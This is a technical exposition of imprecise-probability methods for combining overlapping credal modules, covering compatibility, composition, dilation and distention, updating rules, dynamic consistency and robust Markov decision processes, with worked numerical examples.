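In a credal network each variable has one table, and the tables always combine. Teams that study overlapping groups of variables have no such guarantee. Suppose A, B and C each have two values, and three teams study the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C. Three variables with two possible values must always contain a matching pair, so

P(A = B) + P(B = C) + P(A = C) ≥ 1.

If each team finds that its pair matches with probability at most 0.3, the three probabilities add up to at most 0.9, so the three modules cannot all be true. Any two of them could still be true together, and all three teams may agree that each variable is equally likely to take either value. If each upper bound is 0.4 instead, the modules are consistent, but together they imply that each pair matches with probability at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, a lower bound that none of the teams stated.

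| Cap in each module | Range for each pair in the joint model |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None; the modules contradict each other |
| 1/3 | Exactly 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5, as the modules already said |

*Compatibility, coherence and the running intersection property* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2018) gives a precise version in which A always equals B, A always equals C, and B never equals C. Each pair of modules agrees about the variable they share, but no joint distribution fits all three.

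Agreement between pairs is enough if the modules have the running intersection property, which means that we can order them so that each module's overlap with all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier module. The modules A–B, B–C and C–D have this property, because B–C shares only B with A–B, and C–D shares only C with B–C. The triangle A–B, B–C and A–C does not, because whichever module comes last shares both of its variables with the earlier two, and neither of those contains both.

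Miranda and Zaffalon prove that if modules have this property, and any two of them give the same lower expectation to every quantity that depends only on their shared variables, then some joint model reproduces all of them exactly. The property isn't always necessary. For example, three independent fair coins produce a triangle of modules that lacks the property but still fits together. *The marginal problem for sets of desirable gamble sets* (Dąbrowska, Van Camp and Quaeghebeur, 2025) extends the result to a class of choice functions.

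In *Compatibility, desirability, and the running intersection property*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2020) treat the harder case of conditional modules. A joint model may have to add information to some of these modules, as with the caps of 0.4, so they check only whether the modules contradict each other. Their method arranges groups of variables in a tree that has the running intersection property. It sends what each group implies about shared variables towards the root, then sends the combined information back out.

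Suppose the A–B module puts the probability that B = 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability that A equals B at 0.9, whatever the value of B. The probability that A = 1 is then between 0.42 and 0.58. If the B–C module puts the probability that B = 1 between 0.5 and 0.7, combining the two modules narrows the range for B to 0.5 to 0.6 and the range for A to 0.50 to 0.58. The team that studied A and B can therefore narrow its range for A using the work of people who never observed A. For the triangle, the tree has only one group, which contains all three variables, so the method saves no work.

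### Composing modules that overlap

The joint model can still leave the relationship between some variables undetermined. Suppose B is a fair coin, and A and C each have a 0.5 chance of heads whether B lands heads or tails. The modules A–B and B–C fit together, but they allow A and C to always match or always differ, because no team observed A and C together.

Vejnarová, in *Credal Compositional Models and Credal Networks*, fills such gaps with an assumption of independence. The composition of two modules takes each pair of extreme points that agree on the shared variables, multiplies them, divides by their shared marginal distribution, and forms the convex hull of the results. If p₁ is a distribution over A and B, and p₂ is one over B and C, this gives

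p(a, b, c) = p₁(a, b) p₂(b, c) / p₂(b).

A and C are then strongly independent given B, so in the example they match with probability exactly 0.5. This may be reasonable, but neither module contains any evidence for it.

If two modules agree on the shared variables, the composition reproduces both and their order doesn't matter. With three modules, the grouping can matter. Suppose one team has a module for X, another has one for Y, and a third has studied both and found them dependent. Composing the first two modules gives the strong product, which contradicts the third. Composing the second and third first keeps the dependence. Vejnarová proves that the composition reproduces every module if the modules agree in pairs and have the running intersection property in the order the builder adds them.

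Vejnarová and Kratochvíl (2017), in *Composition of Credal Sets via Polyhedral Geometry*, use a revised rule for modules that disagree. For each distribution in the first module, the rule selects the members of the second module whose marginal on the shared variables is closest, and takes from them only the probabilities conditional on those variables. The composition therefore always keeps the first module, even if the second has to change. In one of their examples, the result has 23 extreme points when the modules are composed in one order and 16 in the other.

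For the two teams that disagree about B, composition gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6 if it starts with A–B and 0.5 to 0.7 if it starts with B–C. Miranda and Zaffalon's method gives the overlap, 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping one module's range makes sense if that module describes the place where people will use the model and the other comes from elsewhere, while combining the ranges makes sense if both teams studied the same population. If the ranges were 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.7, combining them would reveal a contradiction, whereas composition would still return a joint model, which is convenient but could hide a serious mistake in one of the modules.

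### Models that can stay silent

A weather module usually makes no predictions about politics, but a standard Bayesian hypothesis has to predict everything. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen instead use models that can abstain from predicting at any step. A weather model, for example, makes a prediction only if the next observation is about the weather. Their poster is part of work on the kind of world model Dalrymple wanted, one that people could check piece by piece.

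Burgess and Cohen report a proof that if the set of partial models contains an accurate one, the combined mixture's predictions become accurate at the steps when that model is active. The learner therefore doesn't need a hypothesis that correctly describes the whole world.

Earlier work on limiting harm from AI systems assumed that such a complete hypothesis was available. Burgess and Cohen were relaxing this assumption and checking that similar limits still held. They had derived an inequality that holds with high probability at the steps when the accurate model is active, and were still trying to prove that its two sides converge.

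The models predict one observation at a time, so the mixture avoids some of the problems with overlapping modules. A politics model can take past weather into account, and multiplying the successive predictions gives a joint distribution. But the theorem gives no guarantee about any part of the world for which no accurate model is active.

### A precise system that learns in parts

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that learns a precise world model in parts. Earlier systems used language models to search for one large program describing a whole environment. Such programs can be learned from little data, but the search grows exponentially with the program's length, and a large program is hard to correct locally. PoE-World instead learns hundreds of small programs, each describing one causal law, such as what happens when a game character touches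 a ladder.

The system combines the programs' predictions as a product of experts. It raises the probability that each program gives to each possible next observation to a learned power, multiplies the results across programs, and rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose one program gives a probability of 0.9 that the character moves right, because the player pressed right, and another gives 0.05, because there is a wall. If both programs have a power of 1, the combined probability is about 0.32. If the second program has a power of 2 instead, the combined probability is about 0.02.

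PoE-World learned models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from a short demonstration. The models were accurate enough for planning and also served as simulated environments for training other agents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say the method scales because it divides a model into small programs. They also found it useful to treat a deterministic game as random, because a score that rewards only perfect predictions gives no credit to a program that is nearly right.

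A product of experts gives a valid distribution unless the experts together rule out every possibility, so conflicts between them can go unnoticed. Suppose three experts each assign probability 0.3 to a match between a different pair of A, B and C. As shown above, these probabilities can't all be correct. Multiplying the experts still gives a valid distribution, in which each pair matches with probability about 0.37, and nothing in the output indicates that this differs from what all three experts assigned.

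PoE-World reduces this risk by fitting its programs to recordings of the whole game, which show how the parts behave together. Teams with separate records don't have such joint data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also report that planning is hard with a model that predicts every small movement, and that the programs rely on the assumption that the world consists of distinct objects whose contacts explain most of what happens.

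## Updating the joint model on an observation

Most observations that arrive after the modules are combined concern only one part of the world. An update is local if the builder can use the observation to revise the relevant module without changing the others. Each team can then keep its own module up to date. If the update is global, someone has to recompute the joint model.

### Updating inside one module

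The strong product allows local updating whenever an observation splits into separate facts about X and Y. Suppose the agent learns that X is in a set A and Y is in a set B. An extreme point p(x)q(y) gives this observation probability p(A)q(B), so for x in A and y in B the updated distribution is

p(x)q(y) / (p(A)q(B)) = p(x | A) q(y | B).

This is the product of two distributions, each updated inside its own module. The mixtures in the set don't complicate updating. Stewart and Nielsen (2022) prove in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that, if every member gives the observation positive probability, updating every member and then adding all mixtures gives the same set as adding the mixtures first and then updating.

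For example, suppose two coins, X and Y, each have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a witness who is right with probability 0.8 reports that Y landed heads. The interval for Y moves to 0.73–0.86, as in the first section, and the interval for X stays at 0.4–0.6. The team responsible for Y can do this calculation without knowing anything about X.

The independent natural extension also leaves the interval for X unchanged when the agent learns something about Y, provided all values have positive lower probability. The builder can then rebuild the joint model from X's module and Y's updated module. The resulting intervals are safe but can be wider than necessary, because rebuilding drops the original model's limits on what the excluded values of Y could indicate about X.

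If the builder judges only that X is irrelevant to Y, observations of X are local, but learning Y can still change the belief about X. In a larger network, the builder can use the directed separation rule to identify modules that an observation leaves unchanged.

### Learning only that two coins match

Now let X be a fair coin and Y a coin with an unknown chance of heads, q. The two are completely independent. The agent learns only whether they match.

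| X | Y | Probability | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | q/2 | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | (1 − q)/2 | No |
| Tails | Heads | q/2 | No |
| Tails | Tails | (1 − q)/2 | Yes |

The coins match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. By Bayes' rule,

P(X is heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q,

P(X is heads | mismatch) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q.

After either observation, the agent's belief about the fair coin goes from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1] if q can be anything from 0 to 1, and to [0.4, 0.6] if q is between 0.4 and 0.6.

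X and Y are independent under every distribution in the set, but this doesn't help because "the coins match" does not split into one fact about X and one about Y. The chance of heads for Y is still q after either observation, so only the belief about X changes. The modules are no longer separate, though, because after a match the coins must show the same face. If the witness now reports that Y landed heads, the interval for X moves to 0.73–0.86 as well.

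How much the interval for X dilates can depend on how the builder joined the other parts. Suppose four other coins each have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent learns whether the total number of heads among X and these coins is even. If it is even, X landed heads exactly when the other four show an odd number of heads. The new interval for X is then 0.4992–0.5008 if the builder joined the four coins by a strong product, and 0.4–0.6 if the builder used an independent natural extension.

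A local observation can dilate a query about both modules. Under the strong product of two 0.4-to-0.6 coins, the probability of a match is 0.48–0.52 before the witness reports. It widens to about 0.43–0.57 after the report, whether the witness says "heads" or "tails". Local updating keeps the calculation inside one module, but it does not guarantee more precise answers about the whole.

### What dilation requires

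In the strict sense, an observation dilates an event E if every possible result H lowers the lower probability of E and raises its upper probability. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, restate their theorems using the ratio

S = p(E and H) / (p(E) p(H)).

S is 1 if E and H are independent under p, above 1 if they are positively associated, and below 1 if they are negatively associated.

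When dilation occurs, E and H are negatively associated under every distribution that minimizes p(E | H) and positively associated under every distribution that maximizes it. If the set of distributions is closed and convex, dilation also requires it to contain one under which E and H are independent. These conditions are not sufficient. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every H, E and H are negatively associated under some distribution with the lowest p(E) and positively associated under some distribution with the highest p(E).

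The fair coin meets the sufficient condition because every distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2, so each one has both the lowest and the highest value. Heads and a match are negatively associated if q is below 1/2 and positively associated if q is above 1/2. Heads and a mismatch have the opposite association.

It follows that an observation cannot dilate E if the two are independent under every distribution. Strong independence between them also rules out dilation if every result has positive lower probability. So does epistemic irrelevance of the observation to E, since E's interval then stays the same. Irrelevance of E to the observation is not enough, as the earlier example of a fair coin with an unknown link to a second coin showed. Dilation depends on the relation between E and the observation. In the matching example, the agent knows that X is independent of Y, but X is independent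 of the match only if q is exactly 1/2.

Pedersen and Wheeler also claimed to have a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It requires a negative association under every distribution that brings p(E | H) close to its lowest value, and a positive one under every distribution that brings it close to its highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that this is not sufficient, using the mixtures of two distributions:

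| | E and H | E only | H only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/24 |
| Second | 5/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 17/24 |

The probability of E is 5/8 under the first distribution and 1/4 under the second. After observing H, it is 3/11 under the first and 5/6 under the second. The first distribution now gives the lowest value, and E and H are negatively associated under it because 3/11 is less than 5/8. But the lower probability of E has risen from 1/4 to 3/11, so there is no dilation, even though the claimed condition holds for both H and its opposite.

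In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2019) accepted the counterexample and repaired the theorem. Their new condition compares p(E | H) with the lower and upper probabilities of E over the whole set, instead of with p(E). The repaired theorem is correct, but its condition comes close to restating the definition of dilation, so it explains less than the original claim seemed to.

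The same example shows that dilation need not be symmetric. Learning that E occurred widens the interval for H from 0.25–0.46 to 0.20–0.83, and learning that E did not occur widens it to 0.06–0.89. Learning whether H occurred does not dilate the interval for E.

### Distention

Dilation concerns one event at a time. Stewart and Nielsen ask whether the whole set spreads out. They measure this by the diameter used in the earlier error bounds, which is the largest disagreement between any two members. An observation distends the set if the diameter grows whatever the result.

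In the matching coins example, the observation causes dilation but not distension. With q between 0.4 and 0.6, the diameter is 0.2 before the observation, because the members' probabilities for Y differ by up to that much. Afterwards their probabilities for X differ too, but the diameter is still 0.2.

Distention can also occur without dilation. Stewart and Nielsen consider two distributions over four outcomes, (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), and suppose we observe whether the outcome is one of the first two. The diameter rises from 0.1 to about 0.167 if it is and 0.107 if it isn't, yet no event dilates. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, falls in both cases, from 0.069 to 0.057 or 0.035. So whether uncertainty grows depends partly on the measure. A builder with one query in mind needs to know whether that query dilates,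 but the diameter is more useful for a model that many people will query in different ways.

### Is dilation a defect?

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation counts against sets of probabilities as a model of belief. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, you know nothing about some proposition. White writes the proposition on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin's own markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with the proposition facing up. That seems to tell you nothing about whether it landed heads, but your probability for heads goes from 1/2 to [0, 1].

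White adds that you knew this would happen. Under the reflection principle, your beliefs now should match the beliefs you expect to have later, so if both possible results lead to [0, 1], you should apparently have started there. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation also conflicts with a theorem of I. J. Good. Good proved that free information never makes an ordinary Bayesian's decision worse in expectation, but an agent whose beliefs will dilate may refuse a bet it had planned to take, and so may even pay not to look.

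The reply to the first charge is that the observation is relevant. An agent who knew that q was 0.9 would raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 after a match. An agent who doesn't know q doesn't know whether to raise or lower that probability, and the wide interval reflects this. Gong and Meng give a less artificial example in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. In a clinical trial, two patients, Oreta and Tang, receive two different treatments at random. Before the assignment, the chance that Oreta improves more is 1/2 by symmetry. Once we know who received which treatment, that chance depends on how the treatments and patients compare, and we may know nothing about that.

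Each distribution in the set does satisfy the reflection principle, since the average of q and 1 − q is 1/2. The beliefs after a match and after a mismatch also differ, even though their intervals are the same. For example, the distribution with q = 0.6 gives heads a probability of 0.6 after a match and 0.4 after a mismatch. The conflict with Good's theorem is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the agent does, not just how we describe its beliefs.

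Another argument for dilation is that after a match, "X is heads" and "Y is heads" are the same event, so they must have the same interval. Keeping X at exactly 1/2 would force Y to exactly 1/2 too, although the match is independent of Y under every distribution in the set. Widening the interval for X seems much more reasonable than inventing precise knowledge about Y.

Pedersen and Wheeler try to preserve part of White's intuition. Irrelevance can hold in only one direction, so they suggest that the match could be irrelevant to X even though X is relevant to the match. No single joint model can have both properties here, because heads on X and a match each have probability exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, P(match | heads) then equals P(heads | match) under every distribution, so if one is always 1/2, the other is too. Pedersen and Wheeler construct the set differently for each direction, and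 a builder who wanted both properties would have to maintain two joint models.

They also give a betting argument. Suppose the agent bets 1 on the face of X each time the coins match. If it chooses its guess by tossing another fair coin, its expected gain is zero whatever q is. But an agent who always guessed heads would lose 0.2 per match on average if q were 0.4, so the argument doesn't establish that the probability of heads is still 1/2.

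Their distinction between proper and improper dilation is more useful to a builder. Dilation is improper if the model leaves out something the modeller knows about how the events interact. If a builder uses the free product to join models of two coins in separate rooms, seeing one coin will dilate the belief about the other. Adding the missing judgement of independence fixes this without changing the update rule.

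### Other ways to update

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation: restricting which credal sets an agent may hold, and changing the update rule. The first seems poorly suited to modular models. Learning that two coins landed the same way dilates the belief about the fair coin whenever the interval for the other coin extends to both sides of 1/2. Banning such cases would prevent two reasonable modules from appearing in the same model, and no team could tell whether its module was acceptable without seeing the others.

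Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single update rule is correct for imprecise models. Infra-Bayesian agents, for instance, also keep track of payoffs in the cases that the observation ruled out. Gong and Meng compare two other rules with the usual one, which updates each distribution in the set separately and which they call the generalized Bayes rule.

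Dempster's rule works with weights on sets of outcomes, like those for the unpainted balls. It keeps the part of each set that fits the observation and rescales the weights. In one of Gong and Meng's examples, a boxer fights a wrestler, and a witness says that the result matched a fair coin toss, where heads matches a win for the boxer and tails a win for the wrestler. With no information about the fighters, the weights are 1/2 on "heads, either winner" and 1/2 on "tails, either winner". After the witness speaks, these become 1/2 on "heads, boxer" and 1/2 on "tails, wrestler". The probability of heads stays at 1/2, but the boxer's chance of winning goes from [0, 1] to 1/2. It would also become 1/2 if the witness had said that the result and the coin didn't match. Gong and Meng call this contraction, the opposite of dilation. It seems worse than dilation for a modular model, since one team's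 module becomes precise because of someone else's coin toss.

Their prisoner example compares all three rules. The authorities will spare one of A, B and C, chosen at random, and a guard truthfully names either B or C as someone who will die. If A is the one spared, the guard names B with unknown probability r. After hearing "B", A's chance of survival is

(r/3) / (r/3 + 1/3) = r / (1 + r),

which ranges from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same after "C", so the usual rule dilates A's chance from 1/3 to 0–1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 after either name. The geometric rule, which divides the lower probability of "A lives and the guard says B" by the lower probability of "the guard says B", gives 0 after either name.

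Both alternatives lead to a sure loss. Under Dempster's rule, the agent would sell for 1/3 a ticket that pays 1 if A lives, then buy it back for 1/2 whatever the guard said. Gong and Meng show that the usual rule cannot produce contraction or a sure loss, though it is the most prone to dilation.

Another proposal is to drop members of the set that gave the observation a very low probability. This can help when a vacuous belief would otherwise never change, but it doesn't prevent dilation in the matching example, because every value of q gives a match the same probability. It can also link modules that were separate. Suppose two coins with chances between 0.4 and 0.6 both land heads, and the rule keeps members that gave the observation at least half the highest probability in the set. Each team, updating on its own coin, keeps 0.4, because 0.4/0.6 is about 0.67. But the rule drops the pair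 in which both chances are 0.4 when it is applied to the joint model, because 0.16/0.36 is about 0.44. The remaining set is no longer a strong product, and the teams would have had to coordinate to reach it.

An agent can also decline to update some beliefs. Henry Kyburg's theory uses the most precise estimate that the evidence supports, and Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed a second-order test of whether a particular observation is worth using for a particular event. Such policies can keep the fair coin at 1/2. But if the agent also accepts that the coins match and leaves Y at 0.4–0.6, it holds two different beliefs about the same event, and its answer depends on whether someone asks about X or Y.

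## Planning with modules over several steps

An agent usually has to act on its beliefs more than once. Under the worst-case rule, it chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. When observations dilate its beliefs, this rule can make the agent abandon a plan it was right to make.

### A bet that the agent plans to accept and then refuses

Take again the fair coin X and an independent coin Y, whose chance of heads, q, can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will learn whether the coins match. It can then pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if X landed heads. There are four possible plans:

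| Plan | Expected value | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy in either case | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Buy only after a match | q/2 − 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Buy only after a mismatch | (1 − q)/2 − 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore plans to buy in either case. But once it learns that the coins match, the probability of heads dilates to [0, 1], and the ticket's lower expectation falls to −0.45. The same happens after a mismatch, so the agent refuses the ticket whatever it learns. It also refuses if it knows only that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because the lower expectation is then −0.05.

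The purchase is worst after a match if q is 0, and worst after a mismatch if q is 1. No single value of q makes it bad in both cases. The agent had to use the same q for both cases when it planned, but after the observation it considers only the case it is in.

Dynamic consistency rules out such reversals. Epstein and Schneider (2002) define it in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* as the requirement that if two plans are identical up to now, and the agent will rank one at least as high as the other whatever it learns next, then the agent already ranks that plan at least as high. The requirement fails here because the agent prefers refusing after either observation but prefers buying beforehand.

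### Rectangular sets and their price

Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who follows the worst-case rule is dynamically consistent exactly when its credal set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Suppose the first observation has two possible results, H₁ and H₂. Rectangularity requires that for any distributions m, p₁ and p₂ in the set, the set also contains

m(H₁) p₁(· | H₁) + m(H₂) p₂(· | H₂).

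The same must hold at every later observation. The set then includes distributions that take their probabilities for the next observation from one member and their probabilities for what follows from others. An agent makes these same combinations when it works backwards from the last step and takes the worst case separately in each branch, so the worst case it plans for is the one it will later act on.

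For the coins, let a be the probability of heads on X after a match and b the probability after a mismatch. In the original set, a = q and b = 1 − q, so b is always 1 − a. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets a and b vary separately. A match still has probability 1/2, so the prior probability of heads on X becomes (a + b)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. With this larger set, the ticket's lower expectation is −0.45 from the start, so the agent never plans to buy it.

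The agent is now consistent, but it has lost the module "X is fair", which nobody doubted, and the independence of the coins. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, each coin has a 0.75 chance of heads, but the probability of two heads is 0.5 instead of the 0.5625 that independence would give.

How much the set must grow depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent learns Y and then X, the original set is already rectangular, because X has a probability of exactly 1/2 whichever value Y takes. If the agent sees two imprecise coins one after the other, the smallest rectangular set containing the strong product is the irrelevant natural extension, which leaves each coin's interval unchanged. The larger set did not preserve the fair coin's module because the observation concerned both coins at once.

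Rectangularity can also discard information within a single module. Epstein and Schneider use an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and suppose that the chance of drawing blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent will first learn only whether the drawn ball is green.

| | Ticket on blue or green | Ticket on red or green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation at the start | 2/3 | 1/2 |
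| After learning that the ball isn't green | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| At the start, with the smallest rectangular set | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The agent initially prefers the ticket on blue or green. If the ball isn't green, the agent prefers the other ticket, and if the ball is green, both tickets pay 1. The rectangular set resolves this conflict by reversing the initial preference, which had seemed sensible. It also allows the chance of red to range from 0.2 to about 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Iyengar (2002) explains in *Robust dynamic programming* that using the rectangular set amounts to using an independent copy of the urn for the second step.

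Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is questionable in this example. They defend it where people naturally describe beliefs one step at a time, as with a quantity that rises or falls by 1 each period and whose chance of rising is always between 0.4 and 0.6. They also distinguish the distributions an agent considers possible from the larger set it uses to make choices. A builder could likewise keep the original modules for queries and use a rectangular set for planning. The agent would still report that X is fair, but it would turn down a ticket that is worth 0.05 under every distribution it considers possible.

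An agent that can commit itself can do better by choosing the best complete plan at the start and carrying it out, but the number of plans makes this difficult. With five yes-or-no observations before a single decision to buy or refuse, there are 32 possible histories and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, plans. Working backwards takes only 63 small calculations. The agent could also change its update rule, as infra-Bayesian agents do. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent make updating depend on the plan chosen at the start, so that the agent keeps to it.

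### Robust Markov decision processes

Most work on longer problems uses Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the probabilities for the next state depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often poor. A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition distribution for each state s and action a with a set of distributions P(s, a). Researchers describe the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature, which picks a distribution from the set.

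If nature can choose afresh at every step, without any limits from its earlier choices, the best guaranteed value V satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The agent can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Suppose a machine earns 1 a day while it works and nothing once it breaks, and γ is 0.9. Its probability of surviving each day is between 0.8 and 0.9, or between 0.9 and 0.95 if the owner pays 0.3 a day for servicing. Without servicing, the worst-case value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V is about 3.57. With servicing, V = 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 3.68. An owner who follows the worst-case rule would choose servicing. An owner who used the midpoints of the intervals would skip it, because the values would be about 4.26 without servicing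 and 4.18 with it.

The extra computation is often modest. For one common type of set, the algorithm in Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, the robust version took about twice as long. In his simulated stopping problems, using sets with 95% confidence lowered performance by about 15% if the estimated probabilities were right, but made the worst-case value more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy.

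### When one unknown affects several choices

Iyengar calls rectangularity "a form of an independence assumption", because nature's choice at one step places no limits on its later choices. Suppose a robot must cross a building by corridor A or corridor B, and a crowd that makes one corridor harder to pass makes the other easier. The robot gets through A with probability θ and B with probability 1 − θ, where θ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

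A model that stores a separate set for every state and action is called (s, a)-rectangular. It allows both corridors to have a success probability of 0.1, so the robot can guarantee only 0.1. An s-rectangular model keeps the link between actions in the same state but still treats different states separately. Under this model, a robot that chooses a corridor by tossing a fair coin gets through with probability 0.5 whatever θ is.

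If the unknown stays fixed, the robot may also be able to learn. Suppose θ is either 0.1 or 0.9 and stays the same for two trips. The robot picks a corridor at random for the first trip, then stays with that corridor if it gets through and switches if it doesn't. Its chance of success on the second trip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while it can guarantee only 0.5 if θ may change between trips. The guarantee also falls to 0.5 if θ can be exactly 0.5, because there is nothing to learn in that case. As with one coin tossed twice, storing only the end points of an interval can give a false answer.

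The recursion finds the worst case for each state separately, so it cannot use a link between states, such as a shared unknown. The worst value of that unknown in one state may be the best value in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) shows that, for general sets, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also need to choose actions at random and remember the past. This difficulty motivates the search for manageable special cases in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

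Rectangular problems are easier, though not trivial. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study sets described by linear inequalities. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, they prove that evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time, and so does finding the best policy if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time method would settle a long-standing open problem, because it would also solve parity games in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, their upper bound on the difficulty is higher: PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

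The assumptions about nature correspond roughly to notions of independence. Škulj (2025) makes part of this comparison in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*. In that paper, an imprecise chain under strong independence is a set of ordinary chains whose transition probabilities may change over time, and epistemic irrelevance is more general.

| What nature can choose | Closest notion | Does the recursion find the worst case? |
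|---|---|---|
| A new distribution at each step, after seeing the past | Epistemic irrelevance of the past, given the current state and action | Yes |
| A table of distributions for each step, all chosen in advance | Strong independence | Yes |
| One table for the whole run, with unrelated rows | Repetition independence for each row | Yes, for unlimited discounted runs |
| One unknown that affects several rows | A named choice used in several places | Not in general |

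This table assumes that the agent sees the state and cares about the sum of its rewards. The first three answers also require separate sets for each state and action. In the third case, holding the table fixed makes no difference because the row that is worst for the agent today is also worst tomorrow.

For more complicated goals, or sets that link different rows, the builder needs to know how quickly the unknown can change. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with a data network, where messages return to the same point long before conditions change. Allowing a fresh choice at each visit therefore suits road traffic better than the data network.

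### Models with shared parameters

Some shared unknowns cause no difficulty. In a factor model, each transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. Suppose one factor gives patients a yearly survival chance between 0.90 and 0.95, and another gives a chance between 0.50 and 0.70. A patient with weights of 80% and 20% on these factors has a survival chance between 0.82 and 0.90. With equal weights, the range is 0.70 to 0.825.

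Both patients are worst off when both factors take their lowest values. More generally, the weights are never negative, so the value of a factor that is worst for one state is worst for every state that uses that factor. If nature can choose each factor separately, the recursion needs only one minimisation per factor and gives the right answer even though many states share the factors. The corridors are different because raising θ helps one action and harms the other.

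Factored models are closer to the modular world models in earlier sections. Their state has several components, and each component has its own set of distributions for its next value, given the action and the relevant parts of the current state. For instance, in a network of computers, a machine's chance of failing might depend only on its own condition and that of its neighbours.

In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) assume that the components change independently within each step. Each possible distribution for the next state is therefore a product of one distribution from each component's set, and the worst case is a product of extreme points, as in the strong product. Nature can choose again at the next step. The model thus uses strong independence between components within a step, and irrelevance of the past between steps.

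Trying every product of extreme points can take too long, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare two faster methods that use slightly larger sets. Interval arithmetic bounds each joint probability separately. For two coins with chances of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, it bounds the probability of each of the four outcomes between 0.16 and 0.36, so the probability of a match can range from 0.32 to 0.68. This range is wider than the one under epistemic independence.

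The second method, the McCormick relaxation, replaces each product pq with a new variable h and adds four linear inequalities that link h to p and q. For example, since (p − 0.4)(q − 0.4) cannot be negative, h must be at least 0.4p + 0.4q − 0.16. For the two coins, these inequalities give the exact range for the probability of a match, 0.48 to 0.52.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the methods on seven problems. One was an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with 11,153 states, where higher values are better:

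| Method | Guaranteed value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every product of extreme points | 0.73 | 2,536 seconds |
| McCormick relaxation | 0.73 | 44 seconds |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.65 | 6 seconds |

The McCormick relaxation matched the exact value, to the precision reported, in all seven problems. Interval arithmetic was off by between 8% and 36%.

Modules also reduce the data needed, because many joint states share the same row of a component's table. In the aircraft problem, a learner that treated each joint state separately needed a million recorded runs to reach a particular guarantee, while one that used the components and the McCormick relaxation needed 60,000. The policy's calculated value is a lower bound on its real performance with probability at least 0.9999.

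That guarantee depends on the components being independent within each step. If two machines share a power supply that the model omits, they may fail together more often than any product in the set allows. The builder can fix this by adding the power supply to the state, but the agent may not be able to see whether the supply is working.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observed problem, the agent receives only signals about the state, so it usually needs to remember earlier signals. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show that the guaranteed value can then depend on when nature's choices become fixed, even if each state and action has its own separate set of probabilities. They call this property stickiness and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade causes an unknown drift that stays the same for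 the whole flight, while the effect of wind can keep changing. An intermediate case is a city that might try several places for its drone detectors before settling on one.

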